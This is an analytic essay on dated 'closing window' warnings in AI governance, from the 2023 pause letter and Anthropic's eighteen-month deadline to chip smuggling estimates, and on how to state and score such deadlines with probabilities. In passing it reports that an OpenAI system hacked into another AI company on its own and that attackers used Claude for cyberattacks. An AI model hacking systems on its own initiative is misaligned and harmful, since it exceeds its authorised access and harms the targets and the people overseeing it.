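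The race claim is no easier to test than Barnett's. Its supporters rarely say how large a lead democracies need, how anyone would measure it, or when they would lose it for good. A country that fell behind could catch up, as the Soviet Union did four years after the first American atomic bomb. The loss would be permanent only if AI allowed the leading country to stop everyone else from catching up, which is a prediction about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

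## AI deadlines that have already passed or are about to

Most warnings about governing AI give no date. In 2025, for example, researchers said that the readable reasoning of current models offered a temporary opportunity for safety. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that models were becoming harder to monitor. Because the researchers had named no year, nobody can say whether they got the timing right. A few other people did give dates.

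### The six-month pause

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The signatories wanted the companies to use the pause to write shared safety rules with outside experts, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused to pause.

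No major developer announced a pause. That April, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but it kept working on GPT-4. By December, Google had announced a model that it rated above GPT-4 on most tests.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments," an open letter from March 2023, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and companies turned the request down. People sometimes list the letter among failed predictions, but six months was the length of the pause, not a deadline for starting one. The signatories never said that a pause beginning in October 2023 would be useless, so the letter can't be scored as a claim that a window was closing.

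Some signatories had a stake in the result. Elon Musk, a donor to the institute, had founded a rival AI company, xAI, that same month, and a pause would have given it time to catch up. Academic signatories such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had no such company.

When the six months ended in September 2023, the institute called for regulation instead. In October 2025 it organized a new statement that set a condition rather than a fixed period, asking for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. By October 2026 the leaders of the major developers were themselves calling for a slowdown, according to *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026). The political chance of a pause is therefore probably better than in 2023, although the models are far more capable.

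### Anthropic's eighteen months

Anthropic made the clearest dated claim in *The case for targeted regulation*, published on October 31, 2024. "Governments should urgently take action on AI policy in the next eighteen months," it wrote, because the window for preventing risks in advance was "closing fast". The eighteen months ended on April 30, 2026.

Anthropic was fairly specific about the action it wanted. It wanted governments to make developers publish risk evaluations for each new generation of models, and safety policies stating which model abilities would trigger which safeguards. It also wanted a way to check that these statements were true, and incentives for companies to make their policies strict. Anthropic preferred a federal law in the United States but suggested state laws as a backstop because it feared Congress would be too slow.

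| Law | Adopted | In effect | Main duties for developers of the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Mid-2024 | August 2025 for new models; fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

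The European law was enacted before Anthropic's warning, so it wasn't a response to it. California's law comes closest to what the company had asked for. It punishes false statements but doesn't require an independent audit. New York had a law by the deadline, but developers didn't yet have to obey it. Illinois passed a transparency law in early 2026, according to Amodei, who credits Anthropic with helping to pass all three state laws.

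Congress passed nothing comparable. Its 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent, including ones made with AI, has little to do with catastrophic risk. Five weeks after the eighteen months ended, a federal framework that would override state laws for three years was still a draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

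Governments had therefore taken part of the requested action in time. Whether the window closed is much harder to say, because Anthropic never defined "closed". Its post supports at least three readings, and they get different verdicts:

- *After April 2026, no law could prevent a catastrophe.* Anthropic evidently didn't believe this, since in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe models. But Congress hasn't passed such rules, so nobody knows whether late ones would work. This reading is not scorable.
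- *Dangerous models would arrive before governments had rules to restrain them.* For cyberattacks, this held. Amodei wrote in June that the risks were "clearly here" and that policymakers' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. He thought biological risks "may soon follow", which means that governments still had some chance to act before those arrived.
- *Governments that waited would end up passing bad laws in a panic.* Anthropic did warn of "knee-jerk regulation" that would hold back progress without preventing harm. The United States has no such law so far, so this window has not closed, though rising public alarm makes a hasty law more likely.

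Anthropic's claim as a whole cannot be scored as written, because the warning can be called right on the second reading and wrong on the third.

Anthropic had a stake in the kind of law it proposed. It had followed a similar policy since September 2023 and described such policies as "a prototype" for regulation. Competitors without one would have had to do more to comply. But Anthropic also accepted burdens, and the blocking power that Amodei later proposed would apply to its own models.

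### The forecast behind the deadline

In the same post, Anthropic recalled its 2023 warning that within two to three years the most advanced models "might pose real risks" by helping people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This threat-arrival forecast points to a date between late 2025 and late 2026.

Anthropic supported the claim with test scores. The best score on a set of real programming problems rose from about 2 percent in October 2023 to 49 percent a year later. On hard graduate-level science questions, scores rose from 39 to 77 percent in ten months, while human experts scored 81 percent. These tests measure ability rather than harm, and Anthropic acknowledged that using a model still gave an attacker only a small advantage over ordinary software and the internet, but said that the advantage was growing quickly.

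The forecast held for cyber risks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to do most of the work in an attack on about 30 organizations, and had broken into a few of them. Claude Mythos Preview followed, a model whose hacking ability Amodei thought could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. Evidence from elsewhere matters more, because a company that calls its product dangerously capable is also advertising it. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI because one of its systems had hacked into another AI company on its own, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

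The forecast about weapons can't be scored without a definition of "might pose real risks". In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. If the phrase covers risks that nobody can rule out, the forecast came true within two years. If it means that models clearly give such people a dangerous advantage, Amodei's "may soon follow" suggests that this had not happened by June 2026, when the three years were nearly over.

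Anthropic's own forecast implied an earlier deadline than the eighteen months it announced. Anthropic didn't explain how it had arrived at that number, but the eighteen months ended in April 2026, almost exactly in the middle of the period in which it expected the danger to appear. Laws take time to work. New York left a year between signing its law and enforcing it, and the European Union left two years before its first fines for developers of general-purpose models. With a delay of one year, a law had to pass between late 2024 and late 2025 to be working when the danger arrived.

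In the same post, Anthropic called it critical to develop a regulatory framework "over the next year", meaning by October 2025. That deadline came closer to being met, because California's governor signed SB 53, an AI safety law, a month before it.

The warnings continued in January 2026, three months before the deadline, when Amodei published a 38-page essay about the "real danger" that superhuman AI would do enormous damage unless people intervened quickly, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June he admitted that policy was at least a year behind, which comes close to conceding that governments had missed the deadline. He concluded that they should now do more, not that it was too late.

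### Deadlines in the race with China

People who want the United States to build AI faster have also set dates. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay urging the country to build enormous data centers and stay ahead of China. He thought it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He also warned that American companies' security failures would be "irreversible soon", because the companies would leak the key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months.

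The 24 months ended in June 2026. By then some companies had tightened their security, and Chinese developers were still some months behind the leading American ones. Neither fact settles whether anyone stole the breakthroughs. Successful theft may go undetected, and a Chinese company that makes rapid progress may have stolen ideas, copied the answers of American models or worked things out for itself. The claim can't be scored, and it may not be until somebody opens an archive, as with Soviet missiles. Aschenbrenner also had money at stake, since he started an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI.

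Amodei made a more checkable claim in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to build. If the United States enforced its export controls, China would not get that many chips, and only America and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. Otherwise, China would have them too.

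This claim has an actor, an action, a date and a quantity. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it stood to gain from the controls. The US government has since partly loosened them by clearing sales of advanced chips to Chinese firms. It is too early to judge the claim because the period runs until the end of 2027. Even if China has its millions of chips by then, Amodei's words "at least temporarily" leave it unclear how much the United States would have lost.

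### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Red lines are things that nobody may do with AI, or that no AI system may do, under any circumstances. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on them "by the end of 2026", with "robust enforcement mechanisms", and to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes".

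More than 300 prominent people signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. The lead organizers were Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance group. Some signatories work for companies the rules would bind. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed as an organization.

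With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement. On November 10, 2026, several of them issued the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which affirmed a common responsibility for safe AI and recognized that no state, company or international organization could manage all the risks alone. The declaration is a diplomatic statement, while the campaigners had asked for enforceable rules. On November 11, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reviewed five years of talks on AI safety and found no progress (*Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, 2026). It cited a research project's conclusion that rules are possible only if the United States and China cooperate.

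The target will therefore almost certainly expire unmet on December 31. The signatories put the date and the window in the same appeal, but they didn't claim that an agreement in 2027 would come too late. They expected human control to become "increasingly difficult" the longer governments delayed over the coming years. Their claim about the window can't be scored because they didn't say when it would close.

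The target itself is somewhat unclear, because the campaign deliberately endorsed no particular red lines and left the choice to scientists and diplomats. Some of the red lines it gave as examples were already partly in place. The United States and China had agreed that AI should not control the launch of nuclear weapons, and all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organization, had adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance. One could count these as red lines that governments had drawn before the campaign began, but a stricter standard would exclude them because nobody enforces them.

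On November 24, UN secretary-general António Guterres set the next deadline by urging countries to put AI safeguards in place within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). A different speaker set the previous deadline, and "safeguards" may mean something weaker than enforceable red lines, so this is not quite a renewal. Guterres's term ends on December 31, 2026, so someone else will be in office when the year is up.

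### Congress before the 2026 elections

In September 2026, several technology executives, including Amodei, Altman and Musk, were asking for more government oversight of AI. Congress had little time to respond, because both chambers were meeting only briefly before members went home to campaign until mid-November (Shutt, 2026, *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI*). On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) called the window for acting before the November 3 elections "essentially shut" in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

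Republican senator John Kennedy made a claim about the policy window rather than the danger itself. He said that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the elections, and probably also between the elections and the new Congress. He made an exception for his own proposal to require a "kill switch" controlled by AI companies. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to postpone the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. By late September, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing was a weak one about electricity costs, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported.

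The claim proved correct. The Republican-led Congress reached the elections without restricting AI development, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

The window started to reopen when Democrats won majorities in both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). They will take control in January and plan bills that would require independent testing of advanced models and clarify when developers are liable for harm. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration of President Trump, who in September dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy".

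The number of votes shows how far the window has opened. Democrats could hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to a letter by Hickenlooper (2026), himself a Democrat. If they all voted together, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republicans to reach 67 votes, as well as two-thirds of the House. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, suggested that a crisis could produce such majorities, or that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year. He thought legislation was much more likely than most people expected. But a law that passes only because of a crisis would be the hurried kind that Anthropic warned about in 2024.

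In his November 19 letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, Hickenlooper asked for an AI plan on the first day of the new Congress. He suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems on their own, and argued that every day without action brings the dangers closer. He also called the next two years an "audition" for Democrats before the presidential election, so the deadline also serves the party's political interests. Van Hollen replied within days with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations and stronger export controls.

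Baird proposed a slower timetable, in which Congress would create a commission on AI, give it six months to report, and be ready to regulate "by spring". These dates barely fit together, because Baird made the proposal on October 23, and even a commission that started work that day would not have reported until late April 2027. If the new Congress creates it in January, the report will arrive in July. Baird once led a foundation whose task force helped to shape American intelligence reforms after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which is both relevant experience and a reason to favor commissions.

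### "Likely early next year"

In a September *Behind the Curtain* column, VandeHei (2026) wrote that it wasn't too late to control AI, but that if the White House, Congress and the AI companies failed to act, the chances of worst-case scenarios "will explode, likely early next year". He based this on private conversations with people who understand AI, and said almost all of them agreed. Among other things, he wanted a new body with the power to shut down dangerous models and the start of talks with China.

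Governments will probably miss this deadline, because early 2027 will come before any law that the new Congress is likely to pass. Even then, it will be impossible to score VandeHei's prediction, because he said that a probability would rise without saying how high it was in September or how high it would go. If nothing terrible happens next spring, he can say that the risk rose and the world was lucky. Readers also can't examine the reasons of his unnamed sources, some of whom work for AI companies or the government.

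## How to state an AI deadline so that it can be checked

VandeHei could have made his warning about early 2027 checkable by adding a definition and two probabilities. Most AI deadlines that nobody can score lack similar details, and whoever sets the deadline can supply them in advance.

### A template

| What to write down | Why |
|---|---|
| Actor: who has to act | "Governments" can mean California or every country at once, and one may meet the deadline while the other misses it |
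| Action: what they have to do | Otherwise people can count a weak law or a diplomatic statement as a success or a failure, as they like |
| Harm: what the action prevents, with a size and a last date | Without a last date, the harm can always be still on its way |
| Mechanism: why acting later works less well | People can often check this years before the harm is due |
| Indicator: a quantity that moves as the window closes | Readers then have something to watch besides the calendar |
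| Threshold: the value at which the author will call the window closed | An author who picks the value afterwards can pick any value |
| Dates: the probability that the window has closed by each of several dates | A single date hides whether the author means "almost certainly by then" or "perhaps by then" |
| Signs that it is still open: what would make the author admit this | Authors who never have to answer the question can go on warning forever |
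| Judge: who decides, when, and from which data | Authors have a reason to be lenient with themselves |
| Missed dates: a promise to publish the verdict on the old date before setting a new one | Otherwise the new deadline makes people forget the old one, as happened with Iran |

Each date in a forecast needs a probability. Otherwise the forecaster can choose afterwards which date to defend, as the CIA's director did after the first Soviet atomic bomb test.

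### "Governments have eighteen months to act"

Anthropic's eighteen-month deadline passed in April 2026, but it is unclear whether the warning was right because it had at least three possible meanings. The version below states one of them, that dangerous models would arrive before governments had rules for them, as Anthropic could have stated it in October 2024. The cutoffs and probabilities are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic.

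| Field | Claim of October 31, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Actor | The US Congress and the president |
| Action | Enact, by April 30, 2026, a law that makes developers of the most powerful models publish safety policies and risk evaluations, and has outsiders check both |
| Harm | Before 2031, a cyberattack or biological attack kills at least 100 people or does $10 billion of damage, and an official investigation finds that an AI model gave essential help |
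| Mechanism | A law takes about a year to change what developers do, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once outsiders have copies |
| Indicator | The risk ratings that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish for their own models |
| Threshold | Two of the three say that a model needs their stricter safeguards against biological or cyber misuse, and no such law is in force |
| Dates | 10% by April 2025, 30% by October 2025, 50% by April 2026, 85% by the end of 2027 |
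| Signs that it is still open | Congress acts after the threshold, and the judges find that its law made developers fix serious weaknesses before anyone exploited them |
| Judge | Three people with no ties to AI companies. Anthropic picks one, a critic of regulation picks another, and those two pick the third. They report in May 2026 and in 2031 |
| Missed dates | Anthropic publishes the May 2026 report before it announces another deadline |

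In May 2026, the judges could have reported that Congress had not acted and that two developers had crossed the threshold. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had raised its rating for biological risk to "High" and that Anthropic had moved to its stricter level, ASL-3. By the claim's own measure, the window had closed in the summer of 2025, about nine months before the stated date. The judges would still have to wait to see whether the harm occurred, and whether a later law proved that the window had still been open.

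A good threshold is easy to choose after the fact, but in 2024 Anthropic might have chosen one that its models never reached. The indicator also relies on Anthropic's ratings of its own models, so Anthropic could help its own prediction come true.

### "AI chips will spread too widely to be tracked"

Barnett warns that smuggling and ordinary sales could leave governments unable to find enough of the world's AI chips. Public data on this exist, but different measures support different conclusions.

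Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. By that measure chips are getting easier to track, but Barnett is worried about the absolute number of chips elsewhere, which can grow while their share falls. The world's capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the amount outside the five companies would have roughly quadrupled in the 21 months between those dates.

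Location isn't a good measure either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a chip's location doesn't show who uses it, because companies can rent distant machines through the cloud. Each country's share also depends on the dataset. By location, about 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share at just over 5 percent, because it counts chips by owner and leaves out smuggling.

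Smuggled chips fit the claim best because smugglers deliberately keep them out of the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China as much computing power as 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 3 percent of the world's stock. The 90 percent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

This figure combines two estimates. The first counts almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and news reports about chips that had left the legal supply chain, then adds an allowance for undetected cases, for a total of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the amount each probably sold, which gives 700,000. The interval is wide mainly because investigators might be detecting anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of the smuggling.

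To set a threshold, suppose that governments agree to limit training and then search for smuggled chips. The highest limit in the published proposals is 10²⁷ operations. An H100 running at half speed does about 1.6 × 10²² operations a year, so a year-long run at that limit needs about 63,000 of them. If the searchers find a share *f* of a smuggled stock *N*, the number still hidden is

*N* × (1 − *f*).

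Once this exceeds 63,000, somebody could break the limit with hidden chips alone.

| Share of smuggled chips that searchers find | Smuggled stock that leaves 63,000 hidden |
|---|---|
| 90% | 630,000 |
| 95% | 1.3 million |
| 98% | 3.2 million |

If searchers could find only 90 percent of the smuggled chips, the window has probably closed already. If they could find 95 percent, the smuggled stock would have to double before the window closed. Nobody has measured how well such a search would work, yet the claim depends on this guess more than on anything else. The calculation also assumes that the hidden chips could work together. A cluster of 63,000 H100s in one place would draw over 90 megawatts, according to the power figures in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and would be hard to hide. If the chips were spread over many sites, they would need distributed training methods that researchers are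 still developing.

With 95 percent as the assumption, the full claim could look like this. Again, the probabilities are only illustrations.

| Field | Claim of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Actor | The US government |
| Action | By the end of 2027, require every new advanced AI chip to report its location through hardware that the owner can't switch off |
| Harm | Before 2032, governments agree to limit training but can't enforce a limit of 10²⁷ operations, because enough chips for a larger run are in unknown places |
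| Mechanism | The rule covers only new chips, so it comes too late once enough older ones are hidden |
| Indicator | Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China, which stood at 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
| Threshold | 1.3 million H100-equivalents |
| Dates | 20% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027, 65% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
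| Signs that it is still open | Testers hide some chips, and inspectors find so many that, at the same rate, fewer than 63,000 smuggled ones would stay hidden |
| Judge | A panel with nobody from MIRI, Epoch AI or the chip industry, using the first estimate that Epoch AI publishes for each year. If Epoch AI stops, the panel averages other public estimates |
| Missed dates | If the estimate for the end of 2027 is below 1.3 million, whoever made the claim publishes that result before giving new dates |

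The dates are based on the pace of 2025, when smugglers moved about 480,000 H100-equivalents. At that pace, the total would pass 1.3 million in the spring of 2027. But investigators have broken up several large smuggling operations since 2025, so the claim includes a one-in-five chance that the total won't pass that level until after 2030, if ever.

The panel has to use first estimates because Epoch AI revises its data. In April 2026 it corrected an error that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026). The error was only 5 percent of the total but more than the entire estimate for smuggling. Other researchers get different numbers; an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, for example, put the smuggled total at 452,000. Customs records provide a separate check. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports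 from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### What meeting the deadline is worth

The dates in these claims show when a window might close, but not how much that would matter. For that, the author has to answer two more questions. How likely is the harm if the action comes by the deadline T, and how likely is it if the action comes *k* months later? Each answer is a conditional forecast, a probability that assumes a certain action. The difference,

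P(harm if action by T + *k*) − P(harm if action by T),

is the claimed value of meeting the deadline. It equals the fall in S, the chance of preventing the harm, between the two dates.

For example, Anthropic might have put the chance of a major attack at 6 percent if Congress passed the law by April 2026, and at 9 percent if it passed the same law eighteen months later. Missing the deadline would then add three percentage points, which is a third of the later risk. Someone who estimated 6 and 6.1 percent might support the law just as strongly, but would have no reason to say that time was running out.

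### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25.

Exaggeration makes a forecaster's expected score worse. Forecasters who think an event is 70 percent likely and say so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 90 percent to sound more urgent, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if they answered 50 percent every time.

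Judges can score a spread of dates by treating each date as a separate question. Suppose the estimate of smuggled chips passes 1.3 million during 2028. The table compares the claim above with a flat statement that the estimate would pass that number in 2027.

| Has it happened by the end of … | Forecast in the claim | Score | Flat statement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026? (no) | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
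| 2027? (no) | 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 1 |
| 2028? (yes) | 65% | 0.12 | 100% | 0 |
| 2030? (yes) | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| Average | | 0.11 | | 0.25 |

If it had happened in 2027, the flat statement would have scored a perfect 0. A single score mostly reflects luck, so scores become informative only after many forecasts. This is especially a problem for rare disasters. If no major attack occurs, a 6 percent forecast scores 0.004 and a 9 percent forecast scores 0.008, so it would take a great many such forecasts to show which forecaster was better.

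### Only one branch happens

Congress either passes a law by the deadline or it doesn't, so the forecast of the risk with a law and the forecast without one can't both be scored. Forecasters who expect Congress to do nothing can therefore say that a law would cut the risk almost to zero, with little risk of being proved wrong. Over many claims, scoring the forecasts whose conditions were met exposes people who are badly wrong about those cases, but it doesn't test their estimates of how much a law would change the risk.

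Intermediate indicators help somewhat. If a law reduces the chance of an attack, it should first make developers report more incidents and fix weaknesses faster, which investigators could see within a year or two. They could also compare places. For example, California's law on incident reports took effect a year before New York's will. But this comparison would be weak, because the same few companies operate in both states, so a safeguard they add because of California's law also protects New Yorkers. A catastrophe would also probably affect more than one state.

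The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute has a more systematic way to find intermediate indicators. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that were at least 10 percent likely and would change that probability. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will seriously restrict people's lives in any of several ways, such as freezing assets that affect at least 1 percent of a country's population for over a year.

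A good question is one whose answer would probably change people's minds. Suppose a forecaster thinks extinction is 10 percent likely and a certain warning sign is 20 percent likely. The forecast would rise to 30 percent if the sign appeared and fall to 5 percent if it didn't. Learning whether the sign appeared lowers the expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.08, removing about 11 percent of the uncertainty. Another sign might raise the forecast to 90 percent, but if it has only a one in a thousand chance of appearing, learning whether it appeared removes less than 1 percent of the uncertainty.

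Eight superforecasters rated the questions. Those due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. But the most informative of all the questions compared, which asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, removed only about 6 percent of the uncertainty. The forecasters spent no more than a minute on each question, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The public can forecast ten of the questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a contest that runs until 2100.

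The links in a conditional tree don't have to be causal, so a tree shows which news should worry people but not which action would reduce the danger.

### Why conditional markets can mislead

Prediction markets can also produce conditional forecasts. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if the harm occurs, and they get their money back if the condition, such as the passage of a new law, isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such prices to make decisions, a system called futarchy.

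In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that these prices answer the wrong question. A price shows how likely traders would consider the harm if they *learned* that Congress had passed a law. Congress needs to know what the law would *cause*. The answers differ if something else affects both the law and the harm, as in this invented example:

| | New models look alarming | New models look reassuring |
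|---|---|---|
| Chance of this | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that Congress passes the law | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of harm with the law | 30% | 4% |
| Chance of harm without it | 40% | 5% |

The law lowers the risk in both columns. The overall risk would be 12 percent if Congress never passed it and 9 percent if Congress always did. But Congress mostly passes it when models look alarming, so market prices imply a 21 percent chance of harm with the law and 7 percent without it, which makes the law appear to triple the risk.

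*Prediction Markets are Confounded* has a similar example, in which a market links Hillary Clinton's election to a nuclear attack only because both depend on whether Kim Jong Un still rules North Korea.

Hanson acknowledged in 2013 that prices can mislead when decision-makers know things that traders don't. Replying later to Dynomight, Hanson argued that traders will settle on whichever conditional estimate wins the most bets, and that decision-makers should use it too. But in the invented example, traders win by pricing the harm at 21 percent with the law and 7 percent without it, which would lead Congress to reject a useful law. If traders could see how alarming the models are before trading, they would price the harm at 30 percent with the law and 40 percent without it, and the problem would disappear. Publishing what officials know therefore makes such markets much more useful.

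Choosing the action by lottery would also work, because a random choice reveals nothing about the danger. A partly random rule can also reward traders for honest forecasts, while taking whichever action the market favors doesn't always do so, according to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021). *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in some markets without such a rule, a well-informed trader can profit by steering the decision toward a worse option. A legislature won't pass an AI law by lottery, but an agency could randomly choose which data centers to inspect first and compare the results.

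### Panels, tournaments and published grades

Expert panels on AI give very different answers depending on who is on them. In a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The experts McCaslin and colleagues interviewed averaged 17 percent, but the researchers had found them through recommendations and didn't consider them representative.

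Forecasts for a single year are easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes an AI Digest survey whose participants expected the best score on a test of real programming problems to reach 88 percent by the end of 2025. The score reached 81 percent. The participants underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. These errors were in opposite directions, so they don't show that forecasters generally expect AI to move too fast or too slowly.

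*AI 2027* has received the most detailed grading so far. In February 2026 its authors checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 and concluded that quantitative progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, but programming scores were well behind.

The graders got 65 percent by averaging across categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, partly because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. The length of programming tasks that AI can complete grew at either 104 or 66 percent of the predicted speed, because the authors' original graph contained an error. The score for how much AI speeds up research was low mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the starting point, as one of them explained in the newsletter Second Thoughts.

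The authors were grading themselves, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so others can redo the work. Their scenario had AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They calculated that at 65 percent of that speed, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that they have since shortened their forecasts slightly. This process is close to the template's rule on missed dates. But the forecasts are about when powerful AI will arrive, and even a perfect record on arrival dates wouldn't show when it becomes too late to act.

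Other graders use simpler methods. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This 48 percent hit rate is hard to interpret without probabilities, because it would be excellent for long shots and poor for safe bets. A two-year scorecard for Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* marks claims "open" or "pending" if their dates haven't arrived, so the grader doesn't count them as successes or failures too early.

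### Commitments without a date

Some companies avoid dates by tying action to what their models can do. Anthropic describes its safety policy as having an "if-then" structure, in which the company must apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a defined level of ability. Anthropic explained that it didn't know exactly when the real dangers would arrive, and an if-then commitment doesn't require knowing that. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their ratings for biological risk, which shows that companies do sometimes act on such commitments.

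Legislators could do the same by passing a law now whose testing rules take effect only when a developer reports a certain ability. The trigger has to come early enough to leave time to build safeguards. If the safeguards take 12 months to build and models pose a real danger nine months after the trigger, the safeguards will be three months late. Someone therefore still has to forecast the time between the trigger and the danger.

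Companies also judge for themselves whether the "if" condition has been met. Anthropic pointed out in 2024 that the public had no way to verify whether any company was following its policy or what its tests had found. Anthropic also revises its policy regularly, which is sensible in a new field but would let a company raise a threshold just as a model approached it. By analogy with the rule on missed dates, a company should publish the result under the old threshold before it adopts a new one.

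### What the template can't fix

Nobody can observe the real threshold for losing track of chips, so 1.3 million is a substitute. The estimate could pass 1.3 million while inspectors were still finding nearly everything, or inspectors could fail long before that. An author who is unsure can spread the probability over several thresholds. Someone who considered search rates of 90, 95 and 98 percent equally likely would put the chance that the window has already closed at about one in three, rising to two in three at 1.3 million. Making the uncertainty explicit partly answers the objection that nothing could prove such a warning wrong.

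People can also change an indicator without changing the danger. If the US government licenses a chip for export to China, shipments that would have counted as smuggling become legal, and the estimate of smuggled chips stops rising even though just as many chips arrive. That estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Developers canाskew risk ratings too, because a developer that opposes a law has a reason to rate its models as safe.

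Warnings can also change behavior. If a warning persuades Congress to act, conditional forecasts still work, because the judges score the forecast that assumed action. They work less well when the warning changes the danger itself. A government that reads that chips will soon become traceable may stockpile untraceable ones first, and the published deadline would then help to close the window. Judges can at least check whether chip purchases jumped in the months after the warning.
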